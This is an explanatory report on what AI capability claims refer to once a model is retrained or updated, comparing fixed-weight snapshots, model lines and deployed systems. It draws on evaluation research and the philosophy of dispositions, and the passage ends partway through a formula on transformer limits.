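# What capability claims about an AI system refer to after the system is retrained or updated

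## What a capability claim says and what an update can change

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, such as pass a bar exam or find a flaw in software. Developers publish these claims when they release a system, evaluators test them, and customers and regulators rely on them. Developers also keep changing their systems after release, often under the same name. After a change, it is not obvious what an earlier claim referred to, or whether it is still true of any system in use.

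Suppose that in January an evaluator tests a language model, M, on 500 coding problems. M solves 400 of them, or 80%, and the evaluator reports that M can solve problems of this kind. In April the developer retrains M and releases the result under the same name, and nobody reruns the test. The evaluator's claim could now refer to the model tested in January, in which case nothing that happens in April can make it false. It could refer to whatever model is currently called M, in which case it may have been true in January and false by May. It could also refer to the product that customers use, which contains more than a model and may have changed in February too. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) records a real case in which DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat in service while replacing the model behind it.

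### What M consists of

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. Its architecture is how the units are arranged and connected, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units it feeds. Together they determine what the model computes. Training produces the weights in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples (radiological images, for instance), and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises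 others.

"The developer retrains M" could mean a short round of fine-tuning that starts from the January weights, or a new pretraining run that shares only the name and perhaps some of the data with the January model. A snapshot is one fixed set of weights with its architecture. In either case, the April snapshot differs from the January one, but the two may be closely related or hardly related at all.

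Customers rarely use a snapshot on its own. The developer usually puts a system prompt, a standing set of instructions in ordinary text, in front of every conversation. The developer may also connect tools such as web search or a program that runs code, and add filters that block certain inputs or outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar distinction, in which a model is trained parameters (weights) plus architecture, and a system is a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Usage is not settled. Their review of papers, laws and standards found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI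 model" and related terms, and the boundary between the two was often unclear.

### What a test has to fix

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, express capability claims in the form "M is able to do X", where M names a model and X is the capability, as in "GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam". Anyone testing such a claim has to settle what M is, which queries to give it, what counts as success on a query, and under what conditions the test runs.

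The bearer of a capability claim is the thing the claim is about. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to identify it by name and version, by whether it is a fine-tuned variant, and, where possible, by architecture and parameters. These details still leave open which components count as part of the model. The core of a language model takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that might come next. Producing text also requires a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a sampling procedure, which uses the scores to pick the next token. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and treat everything else as part of the test's set-up, though they grant that the choice is largely one of convention.

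A query is an opportunity for a model to demonstrate the capability. For the capability of adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of such numbers, and success means that the output equals their sum. For M, each of the 500 problems is a query, and the natural success condition is that M's code passes a set of checks. Small choices in the success condition can make scores misleading. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which a newer version of GPT-4 laid out its code differently and the scoring did not account for the change, so the model seemed to have become worse at a coding task. If somebody reran M's test in April and the score fell from 80% to 50%, they would need to rule out this explanation before concluding that M had lost an ability.

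A capability claim also depends on background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, the available tools and the limit on output length. The same query can become different inputs, since the evaluator can present a coding problem alone, after several worked examples, or with a request to reason step by step. These choices can greatly affect the results. Worked examples and step-by-step prompts raise scores on many tasks, and "jailbreak" prompts get models to answer requests they otherwise refuse.

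With all four settled, the January result might be that this snapshot, given each problem once in a bare prompt and with no means of running code, produced passing code for 400 of 500 problems. "M can solve problems of this kind" is a broader claim, because it also covers similar problems outside the 500 and other test conditions, in which M might do better or worse. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners implicitly hold that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds across the queries under at least some background conditions.

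They also think this is too generous, because success can be a coincidence. Tell a model to output 57 whatever the question, then ask for 23 + 34, and it gives the right answer without adding anything. Memory raises the same problem. If M's training data contained the 500 problems with their solutions, the 400 successes are mostly evidence of recall. Retraining makes this a live worry, since the evaluator may have published the problems between January and April and the new training data may include them. (Harding and Sharadin's own account requires, roughly, that the model would reliably succeed if it "tried", in a sense they spell out for machines.)

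### What M can do, tends to do and did

M's score of 400 out of 500 is a performance, which is what M did on one occasion. If the 500 problems are a fair sample of a wider class, the 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points in either direction from chance alone. A capability is what M can reliably do under at least some suitable conditions, whether or not it usually does it. A propensity is how often M does something in given conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes the contrast as what a subject can do versus what it tends to do.

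*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between a capability and a propensity with a hypothetical system that assigns staff to tasks. The system has the capability to find the most productive assignment, and does so when age and gender play no part in the case. When they do play a part, it has a propensity to favour one group, and its assignments get worse. An auditor who looked only at the poor assignments might wrongly conclude that the system was incapable of doing the job.

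Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also give the difference a mathematical form. The standard model of test-taking, which they use for capabilities, sets the probability of success on an item at

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the subject's level of capability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The probability of success is one half when θ equals b, and it always rises with capability. If all 500 of M's problems had the same difficulty and a were 1, a success rate of 80% would put M's capability about 1.39 units above that difficulty, since σ(1.39) is roughly 0.8.

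Propensities do not work like this, because a subject can have too much of one as well as too little. Offer a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless chooser takes the long shot and a timid one takes the $10. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two curves:

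P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the level of the propensity, and A (with an adjustment to a for narrow bands) scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the band and about 50% likely at its edges. For the gamble, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. If u goes to infinity, so that the propensity can never be too high, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

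Their experiments used prompts to steer existing language models to different propensity levels, from −3 to +3. This changed the measured propensity without changing the weights. The result bears on M because it suggests that a propensity claim is more exposed to small updates than a capability claim. A capability requires only that some suitable conditions exist, so a new prompt doesn't change the snapshot's capability as long as somebody could change the prompt back. A propensity is relative to the conditions, so any new prompt may alter it.

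Suppose April's M solves only 350 of the 500 problems, and in 50 of the new failures it responded with a question about the specification instead of writing code. The score may have dropped only because a habit changed. The evaluator could tell M to make reasonable assumptions and see whether it solves those 50 problems again. Trying to get a system to show a capability it has is called elicitation.

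In philosophy, a disposition is a property of behaving in a certain way when certain conditions arise. A thing can have a disposition without ever showing it. A glass, for example, is fragile even if it never breaks. It is fragile even inside packing material that would keep it whole if someone struck it, and philosophers call such protection a mask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) lists "ability" and "capability" among the words that mean roughly the same as "disposition". Its entry *Abilities* (2010) is stricter and reserves abilities for agents. Harding and Sharadin borrow from this literature without deciding whether a language model is an agent, and this report does the same.

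That literature also separates general abilities from specific ones. A batter may have the general ability to hit a home run but be unable to hit one on the next pitch because his bat is broken or he is not in the stadium. The claim about M concerns a general ability, so a server outage tonight does not make it false. A customer who needs working code this afternoon cares about the specific ability, which also depends on the circumstances at the time. A related distinction separates narrow abilities from wide ones. Narrow abilities depend only on a thing's internal make-up, so exact duplicates must share them, while wide abilities also depend on its surroundings. Two copies of the January weights have the same narrow abilities, but their wide abilities differ if only one of them can run its code and read the error messages.

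### Where an update can fall

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into three layers. The lowest layer contains the model's weights. Retraining changes them, and so does quantization, which stores the same numbers at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. Distillation also belongs to this layer. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student is often a smaller network, and the developer may give it the teacher's name.

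The system layer lies above the weights. Here the developer can rewrite the system prompt, tighten a filter, or change the retrieval component, which looks up documents and passes them to the model. This layer also includes tool access, the compute budget at the time of use, and the routing software that decides which of several models handles a request.

The surface-level differences are between the ways people access the system. The chat product and the programming interface, which other companies' software uses to call the model, may behave differently under the same name, and a provider may even swap one model for another during a session.

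An update can make a capability claim false of a product but leave it true of the underlying model. Suppose that in April the developer doesn't retrain M but adds a filter to the chat product that blocks requests for code that opens network connections. Forty of the 400 problems that M solved require such code, so the chat product now solves 360. The weights are unchanged and would still solve all 400 for anyone who could use them without the filter. Disputes over blame can depend on the same distinction. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application, AlienChat, for producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added at the system level had drawn out the behaviour.

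### One name and several things

The question of how many models the developer released between January and April has two correct answers, "one, M" and "two". Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* opens with a similar puzzle. The note "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" contains two words if one counts types (the words "remember" and "homework") and four if one counts tokens (the separate inscriptions). Some sentences make sense only of the type, such as "*War and Peace* has gone through thousands of printings", because no single copy has been printed thousands of times.

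The name M works in a similar way. "M has had two updates this year" cannot be about a snapshot, because a snapshot's weights are fixed by definition. "M scored 80% in January" is about one snapshot. Providers' naming reflects a similar distinction. A family name such as "GPT-5" covers a product line, while a dated identifier is meant to pick out one fixed version. The parallel with words has limits, though. A snapshot is itself a type in one respect, because thousands of servers may each hold a copy. It is also debatable whether a succession of snapshots is a type with instances or more like a single thing that changes over time.

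The claim about M may refer to the snapshot, in which case it is about the January weights and remains true of any saved copy. It may instead refer to the model line, a succession of snapshots released under one name or developed from one another, in which case retraining can change whether it is true. Or it may refer to the deployed system, or to the character the system presents to its users, in which case a new system prompt could matter as much as new weights.

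Choosing among these settles what the claim refers to, which is separate from how well the evidence supports it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and an examiner who tests him only on Yuan vases. The results are evidence about his skill with Ming vases to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike, but his claim is still about Ming vases. Similarly, January's 400 successes can be good evidence about April's M if the retraining was light fine-tuning on customer-service dialogues, and poor evidence if it was a new pretraining run. Whether we call the April release "the same model" or a different one does not affect how likely it is to solve the 500 problems, or how good a guide the January result is to its performance.

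## The view that a claim is about one fixed set of weights

On the narrowest reading, the January claim about M is only about the snapshot that the evaluator tested. Harding and Sharadin develop a view of this kind in detail. It combines an account of what a model's name refers to with an account of what it is for the thing named to be able to do something. One could accept either account without the other, and most of the difficulties that retraining raises come from the account of names.

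### Where the model stops

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its weights (also called parameters) and its architecture. They leave out the hardware and software that run it, because people who say what GPT-4 can do hardly ever mean GPT-4 on a particular set of chips. They think their account would also handle claims about a model on a particular machine, but leaving the machine out is simpler.

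They also leave out what surrounds the core function. Temperature shows why. It is a setting in the sampling procedure, which turns the scores z for the possible next tokens into probabilities by the rule

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where T is the temperature. If only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one comes out 73% of the time when T is 1 and 88% of the time when T is 0.5. The weights are the same in both cases. Evaluators change settings like this from test to test and still regard themselves as testing one model, so Harding and Sharadin count temperature among the background conditions, along with the prompt and the filters. They treat the tokenizer the same way. That may seem odd, since a developer trains a model with one tokenizer throughout, but researchers have raised models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles by cutting up the text differently.

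They generalize this practice into a principle they call the fixed point perspective. To the extent that evaluators hold a feature of the set-up constant across all evaluations of a model, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model, and whatever they vary as background. Evaluators vary prompts, sampling and occasionally tokenizers but keep the weights and architecture fixed, so on this view the model is the weights and architecture.

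The principle draws the boundary of M differently where evaluation practice differs. Suppose outside researchers can reach M only through a chat product whose system prompt never changes. Every evaluation then holds the prompt constant, so the prompt counts as part of M. If the developer later publishes the weights and people start testing without the prompt, the prompt no longer counts as part of M, although nobody has altered anything in M. Harding and Sharadin can accept this because they regard the choice of boundary as largely conventional, to be settled by what is most useful for evaluating models. They would also extend the boundary when software chains many model calls together in complex ways, treating the chain as a change to the architecture and so as a new model. They leave how complex the chain must be to judgement.

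The principle is also circular. Finding what stays constant across all evaluations of a model requires already knowing which evaluations are of the same model. An evaluator who tests M in January and again in April, and considers both to be tests of M, has held the name and the 500 problems constant and let the weights vary. The principle does not rule this out. Fixed weights must therefore be justified by their usefulness, which is the reason Harding and Sharadin themselves give.

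On this view, fine-tuning produces a second model. Every training run starts from some set of numbers. In pretraining these are usually random, and in fine-tuning they are the finished weights of an earlier model. A developer who fine-tunes a model M could equally say that she is training a new model starting from M's weights, and nothing in the process would show which description is correct. Tuning and training differ only in degree, so Harding and Sharadin think the only principled approach is to count two models, one before the tuning and one after.

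This argument goes slightly too far, because people can have good reasons to distinguish things that differ only in degree, such as warm and hot water. It does establish that no sharp natural boundary separates a light fine-tune from a new training run. Anyone who says that light fine-tuning leaves M the same model will have to say how much change makes a different model, and defend that threshold.

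### Success when the model tries

Philosophers have long analysed abilities with a conditional, on which a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. The idea goes back at least to G. E. Moore in 1910. It has well-known problems as a complete theory of human ability, but Harding and Sharadin think that its core works for machines. They add it to practitioners' usual requirement of reliable success under some background conditions. The result is this definition:

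An AI system can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across queries for X, it succeeds at X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

Being "directed at X" takes the place of trying to do X, and it doesn't require that a model want or intend anything. An output is directed at addition if "it is adding" is better than rival explanations at predicting what the model would have produced in slightly different circumstances. Harding and Sharadin's test for this requires that the output change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter to the task.

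Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. To test whether it is adding, an evaluator changes 23 to 24, which should change the answer to 58. She then rephrases the original question as "the sum of 23 and 34", which should leave the answer at 57. If the model gives both answers, its output counts as a successful attempt at addition.

If the evaluator puts "whatever I ask, output 57" in front of the question, the model again answers 57, however the sum is worded. But it still answers 57 when the 23 in the sum is changed to 24, so it isn't adding. If it is instead repeating the number in the instruction, changing that number to 61 should change the answer to 61, and changing "output" to "say" should leave the answer the same.

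Harding and Sharadin use another case to show why the rewording matters. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 will sometimes give the correct sum, 57, by luck. Changing 23 to 24 will usually change its output, as it should. Replacing "+" with "plus" will usually change it too, but would not change the output of a model that was adding.

A model can try to add and still fail. If it answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34, however the evaluator words the questions, it is trying to add and getting the sums wrong, and those failures count against the capability. The evaluator discards the answer of 57 given under the "output 57" instruction because it counts neither for nor against the capability.

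If the 50 April responses in which M asked a question instead of writing code are not attempts, the evaluator discards them and divides the 350 successes by 450, which gives about 78%. The January figure was 80%, assuming that M attempted everything, so the drop is about two points instead of ten, and chance alone could easily produce it. The same procedure also discards some successes. Suppose the evaluator changes a detail in each January problem so that the old solution no longer works, and in 40 cases M produces the old solution anyway. Those 40 look like recitation, so the evaluator discards them, and the January result falls to 360 out of 460, or about 78%.

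Harding and Sharadin admit that the test has limits. For a task such as translation, almost any change to the wording changes the task, which leaves no irrelevant change to try. Behaviour cannot separate two capabilities that would produce the same outputs everywhere, and in some cases an evaluator may have to examine the computation inside the model. They also distrust results that rest on few attempts. If M tried only 20 of the 500 problems and solved 19, the 95% would be weak support for any general claim. (The distinction between trying and succeeding also underlies what they say about training from human feedback and about content filters, which bear on other views of the bearer and on whether training removes capabilities.)

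One weakness of the definition is that it requires the model to succeed only in *some* set of background conditions, which may include tools. If M has access to a second program that writes excellent code, M may reliably pass the problem along and return a correct answer that changes when the problem changes. It would be strange to credit M's weights with the ability. The requirement that the model be trying excludes prompts that simply contain the answer, but it is less clear that it excludes this case. Harding and Sharadin's remark that complex scaffolding makes a new model suggests a solution, since the success would then belong to M and the second program together. But the definition of capability would then not settle such cases by itself, because the answer would also depend on what counts as part of the model.

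### The case for fixed weights

Two evaluators with copies of a snapshot can compare the weights to check whether they have the same model. If the weights match but their results differ, they know to look for the cause in the prompts, the sampling or the scoring. Someone with a saved copy can also rerun January's test two years later. A product name alone doesn't let evaluators do any of this.

The exactness also lets researchers state capabilities mathematically. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how reinforcement learning affects reasoning, starts from the probability P_θ(q) that a model with parameters θ solves task q within a limited computing budget. The model's feasible set is the tasks it can reliably solve, meaning those for which this probability is at least some threshold δ. Tasks for which the probability is practically zero are out of its reach, and it solves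 the tasks in between on some attempts but not others. If δ is 0.9, a problem that M solves 95 times in 100 is within its capability, while a single success in 50 attempts is a lucky guess. Because the probability depends on θ, each set of weights has its own feasible set, and "the feasible set of M" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the weights.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on a well-known mathematics test gives little idea of which individual problems the model will solve. They regard such averages as facts about the benchmark and the system together. They instead rate each task on 18 scales by how much it demands of, for example, logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and rate each system's abilities on the same scales. If a system's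 abilities on four of the scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, they predict failure because the system has only 2 on the second scale, where the task needs 4. Such a profile is more plausibly a property of the snapshot than an average score is.

Measuring a capability also requires the weights to stay the same throughout testing. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, meaning stable features of a system that link conditions to behaviour. To measure one, they argue, a researcher has to form a hypothesis about which features of the context matter, measure those features independently, and then map how the probability of the behaviour changes as they vary. They think that benchmark averages skip these steps, as do statistical models that estimate a single ability from right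 and wrong answers. Suppose a researcher tests how M's success depends on the length of a program, working up from 10 lines to 1,000 over several weeks. If the developer replaces the weights halfway through, the researcher can no longer tell whether M failed on the long programs because of their length or because the weights had changed.

Voudouris and colleagues' approach also gives an evaluator more to report than Harding and Sharadin's does. Harding and Sharadin ask whether *any* suitable conditions exist, which has a yes-or-no answer, while Voudouris and colleagues map how success varies with conditions. If two snapshots could both write working code, one with almost any prompt and the other only with a carefully built one, the map would show the difference.

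Perhaps the best argument for the view is that it makes capability claims stable. A snapshot's internal make-up never changes, so its narrow abilities never change either. If the January weights reliably succeed under some background conditions, that remains true for as long as anyone keeps the weights. Suppose that in June an evaluator discovers a prompt that raises the January snapshot's score from 400 to 460. The snapshot had that ability all along, so January's estimate was too low. If the claim were about "M" in the looser sense, a higher score in June wouldn't show whether the estimate had been too low or M had improved, because the developer might have changed M in the meantime.

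A capability need not be a thing inside the weights, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) opposes the assumption that it must be. The paper considers the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account of testing, on which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores. This standard is hard to meet for language models, since somebody would have to show that a real internal structure corresponds to each capability. Research on models' internal workings might one day supply the evidence, but the paper places the burden of proof on those who defend the causal account. It prefers a "nomological" account, on which a term such as "reasoning ability" gets its meaning from its regular connections with other such terms and with observed results.

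Both the causal and the nomological accounts are compatible with the view that a capability claim is about one fixed set of weights. On the causal account, the January claim attributes an internal structure to the January snapshot. On the nomological account, it places the same snapshot in a pattern of results. What a capability is and what has it are separate questions, so evidence against internal structures would not show that the January claim was about something other than the January weights.

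### Too many models

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, one of which might change a weight from 0.3 to 0.299995. On the fixed-weights view, each step produces a new model, so a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps produces 1,000 new models, almost all of which are overwritten without being saved. Quantizing M, which means rounding its weights, also produces a new model, even if no customer could tell the difference.

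The view is ambiguous about what makes two models the same. Harding and Sharadin describe their criterion as parameters and architecture and also, "in other words", as the function that the model computes. But if somebody reorders the units in one layer of a network and moves their connections with them, the list of weights changes while the function stays exactly the same. Whether rounding produces a new model also depends on where it happens. If the developer rounds the stored weights, the parameters have changed, so there is a new model. If the chip rounds its intermediate results, the model seems to be the same, because this looks like a fact about the hardware, which Harding and Sharadin leave out. The effect on the outputs could be similar in both cases.

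A defender of the view can argue that allowing even small differences in weights leads to a contradiction. Suppose that two snapshots count as the same model when their weights differ by less than some small amount, and that each training step changes the weights by less than that. Then each snapshot is the same model as the next, from the starting snapshot to the one after step 1,000. Because identity is transitive, the first and last snapshots must also be the same model. But their weights may differ by far more than the permitted amount, in which case the rule also implies that they are different models. A rule of this form therefore can't define identity, though it can define similarity, which is what an evaluator needs to judge whether January's results are still a good guide.

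The large number of models is also a smaller problem than it seems. Different models can share a capability, as different people can all speak French. One small training step normally barely changes the probability that M solves a given problem, and all 1,001 snapshots in the run, including the starting one, may be able to write working code. The evaluator can make a single claim about all of them. The drawbacks of the view are some clumsiness in speech and ID numbers for things that nobody needs to name. The view is also inconsistent about whether a model is its parameters or the function they compute, but this is a small flaw that a defender could fix by choosing one of the two.

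### What people mean by a product's name

The objection from ordinary usage is harder to answer. A customer who says "M is good at code" has probably never heard of snapshots. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that "an AI system" can perform, and how competently. Officials and journalists tend to talk this way too. Carro and colleagues borrow the phrase "identity conditions" from Harding and Sharadin and keep their distinction between the thing tested and the test conditions, but they say the subject of a capability claim is usually an AI system.

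Harding and Sharadin defend leaving out hardware by arguing that neither ordinary speakers nor engineers usually care about it when they attribute capabilities. This appeal to ordinary usage could also count against fixed weights, since ordinary speakers don't usually care which snapshot they are talking about either. Harding and Sharadin themselves mention GPT-4's apparent decline on a coding task "between model updates", where "GPT-4" has to cover at least two sets of weights.

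Defenders of this view can reply that they are proposing a useful way to state capability claims precisely, while leaving everyday speech as it is. Most everyday sentences can then be translated into claims about particular snapshots. "The mayor speaks French" is about whoever holds the office, so it can become false after an election even if nobody's French has changed. In the same way, "M is good at code" can mean that the snapshot now in service under the name M is good at code. "M has got worse since January" means that the snapshot in service now is worse than the one in service in January. These translations are longer than the originals, but they make it clear what a test would have to compare.

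Some product claims do not fit this view because they describe what users can do with a model rather than what the model can do. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "M is able to X" from "U is able to X using M", where U is a user. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that cannot create malware itself. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly observes that success on a test depends on how someone asks the system to do the task, and therefore in practice on the user's skill. An advertisement promising that customers can build a website in an afternoon is partly a claim about the customers' abilities, so it cannot be about a set of weights alone.

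So the view works well as an account of what an evaluator should write in a test report, but less well as a description of what most people have in mind when they use the name. The translations are true in the same cases as the original sentences, but this doesn't show that speakers were thinking of snapshots. Someone who believes M is a single thing that changes over time will say the translations leave that thing out.

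### Whether every claim lapses at an update

If the January claim is about the January weights, it doesn't cover the model that customers use after the developer retrains M in April. The April snapshot is a different model, and nobody has tested it. If a developer updates a product every few weeks, evaluators would keep describing models that had just gone out of service, and a regulator might reasonably question the purpose of such claims.

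Strictly, the January claim has not lapsed, because it is still true of the January snapshot. The evaluator has no claim about April's M because she hasn't tested it, and the same would hold on any view that took the change seriously. She does have evidence about April's M, since a test of one model can be informative about another.

In an example from Harding and Sharadin, an evaluator can't get the January snapshot to solve a certain kind of problem, but the model solves such problems reliably after fine-tuning that takes very little computing power compared with the original training. Harding and Sharadin count the tuned model as a different model, but they take its success as indirect evidence that the January snapshot already had the ability, since so little training could hardly have built it from nothing. They suggest that limited fine-tuning could be a practical alternative to searching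 through endless prompts, and that the computing power required might measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

Success after a small amount of tuning does not always show that the model already had the capability. Suppose the problems use a software library that came out in March. Tuning M on ten pages of the library's documentation might be enough for it to solve them and would take very little computing, but the January snapshot would still have been unable to write code for a library it had never seen. An evaluator who relies on light tuning therefore has to check what was in the tuning data as well as how much computing the tuning took.

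In this example, what the tuned model can do is evidence about the original. The customer in April needs to infer in the other direction, from the original to the updated model. Knowing that the update took little training is less reassuring there, because a small change can also stop a model from doing something it used to do. Some of the January work remains useful however much the developer changed. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the task ratings don't depend on which model takes the test, so an evaluator who has rated the 500 problems can keep those ratings and needs to run only the new snapshot. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison between models gives each one the conditions in which it does best. If January's M and April's M are two models, a retest is such a comparison, and the prompt that suited the January snapshot may not suit its successor. Evaluators often hold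 the prompt fixed for every model instead, as the developers of the HELM evaluation framework chose to do. A drop from 400 to 350 might then mean that April's M is less able, or only that the evaluator is still using January's prompt.

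## The view that a claim is about a model line or a kind of model

Customers who say that M has improved since January seem to be talking about one thing that was worse then and is better now. The natural candidate is the model line, since a snapshot's weights are fixed. If we take this way of talking at face value, "M can write working code" is about the line, and retraining changes M roughly as practice changes a pianist.

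Nobody seems to defend this view as a named position, so the version here is a reconstruction from how developers, customers and reviewers talk. In its strongest form, the view is that a capability doesn't belong to any particular weights, since very different weights can provide it, and that people usually want to know about something that will outlast the January weights. A company deciding whether to build a product on M cares little about a snapshot that the developer will withdraw in April. The same reasoning applies to broader kinds, such as transformers or language models in general.

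### One disposition, several bases

A glass breaks when struck partly because of its microscopic structure. Philosophers call that structure the causal basis of the glass's fragility, meaning the property that, together with the blow, is enough to make the glass break. In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) hold that every disposition has a causal basis and is distinct from that basis.

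The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two of their arguments that a disposition is distinct from its basis. The first is that some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules. If fragility were identical with each of these bases, the bases would be identical with each other, and they aren't. The second argument assumes that "brittleness" and the name of some microstructure each pick out the same property in every possible situation. If brittleness were in fact that microstructure, the two would then be identical in every possible situation. But brittleness might have had a different basis, so they are two properties.

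Prior and Jackson later concluded that a disposition is a second-order property, the property of having some other property that causes the relevant behavior. On this account, M's ability to write working code is the property of having some weights or other that produce working code when M is given a coding problem. The January and April weights could both fit that description even if every weight differed and the two snapshots used different algorithms.

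David Armstrong disagreed, and identified each disposition with its basis. If he is right, "can write working code" might stand for one property in January and another in April, which is a problem for the line view. Stephen Mumford's position is less of a problem. He identifies each *instance* of a disposition with an instance of its basis, but not the disposition in general, so two versions of M could still share an ability.

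Even if Prior, Pargetter and Jackson are right, their arguments are about the ability, and the dispute with the fixed-weights view is about what has the ability. Harding and Sharadin can agree that two snapshots with different weights share a capability. The line view also needs something that persists while the weights change. A bridge that can carry 40 tonnes may still be able to after engineers have replaced every girder, because there was a bridge there throughout. The two views differ on whether there was an M there throughout. The distinction between a disposition and its basis therefore removes one objection to the line view, that new weights must bring a new capability, but doesn't establish the view.

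Prior, Pargetter and Jackson also hold that dispositions do not cause anything. When a fragile object breaks, the basis of its fragility is enough to cause the breaking, so they conclude that the fragility itself is not a cause. Others reply that an event can have more than one sufficient cause. If Prior, Pargetter and Jackson are right, M's capability helps us predict that it will solve the next problem, but the weights in service cause it to do so. An engineer who wants to know why M fails on long programs will then have to study a snapshot, even if everyone else naturally talks about the line.

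### Cars, drugs and software

People say that a car model is reliable, that aspirin lowers fever, and that a spreadsheet program can open old files. None of these claims is about a particular car, tablet or copy of the program, so it would be odd if "M can write working code" had to be about one set of weights.

How much this supports the line view depends on the comparison. Every aspirin tablet contains the same active compound, so a trial on some tablets is informative about the rest. Aspirin therefore looks more like one snapshot with many copies than a series of different snapshots. Car models are a closer comparison, since a manufacturer can change the engine and keep the model name, but careful buyers ask about the year for that reason. Software is the closest. This year's spreadsheet program may share little code with the version from 20 years ago, and people still say that "it" can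 open old files. But the developer usually keeps that feature on purpose and tests for it before each release. M's developer may or may not be doing the same for coding.

### Four things "M can do X" could mean

A claim about a model line does not specify which versions must have the capability for the claim to be true. "M can do X" could mean that some version of M can, that every version can, that versions typically can, or that the current version can.

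Suppose M has had four versions, which scored 60, 85, 40 and 90 on a test. A version counts as able to do X if it scores at least 80, and "typically" means more than half of the versions so far.

| Latest version | Score | Some version can | Every version can | Versions typically can | Current version can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | 85 | true | false | false | true |
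| 3 | 40 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | 90 | true | false | false | true |

After the fourth release, the claim is true if it means "some" or "current" and false if it means "every" or "typically", since exactly half of the versions reach 80. If a fifth version scored 82, "typically" would also be true, because three of the five versions would reach 80.

Updates also affect the readings differently. Once one version can do X, "some version can" stays true whatever is released later, and once one version has failed, "every version can" stays false. The current-version reading can switch between true and false with each release, as it did three times here. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether M "lost" a capability in its third version.

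"Typically" is the least definite of the four. If the versions were in service for one, seven, one and three months, and M could do X in ten of those twelve months, someone counting by months would call the claim true. A similar difficulty affects David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's analysis of dispositions, on which a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the situations in which it is struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is very hard to say how to weigh those situations against each other. Anyone who makes a "typically" claim about M should say what they are counting.

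The appropriate reading depends on the purpose. A customer choosing a coding assistant wants to know about the current version. A security official who asks whether M can write working exploits should probably care about "some version" if the developer has published the old weights, because anyone with a copy of version 2 can keep running it after version 3 comes out. A business that wants to rely on M for years would like the claim to hold for "every version", including future ones.

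Someone who holds that capability claims are about fixed weights can restate all four readings as claims about snapshots. To that extent, a model line is only a convenient way to group snapshots. The view that claims are about a line adds more when a claim covers versions that nobody has tested or built, and there is still good reason to believe it.

### A limit that holds for any weights

Mathematics can supply such a reason. Most current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text, a step called attention, and then transforms the result at each position. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what transformers can compute that holds regardless of their weights.

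Their theorem concerns inputs of n tokens and makes several assumptions. The number of layers, d, stays the same however long the input is. Every number inside the computation takes up at most c log n bits for some constant c, and the functions inside each layer need correspondingly little memory. The model also answers in one pass, without reading back any of its own output. Under these assumptions, a threshold circuit can simulate the transformer with a depth of

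3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d.

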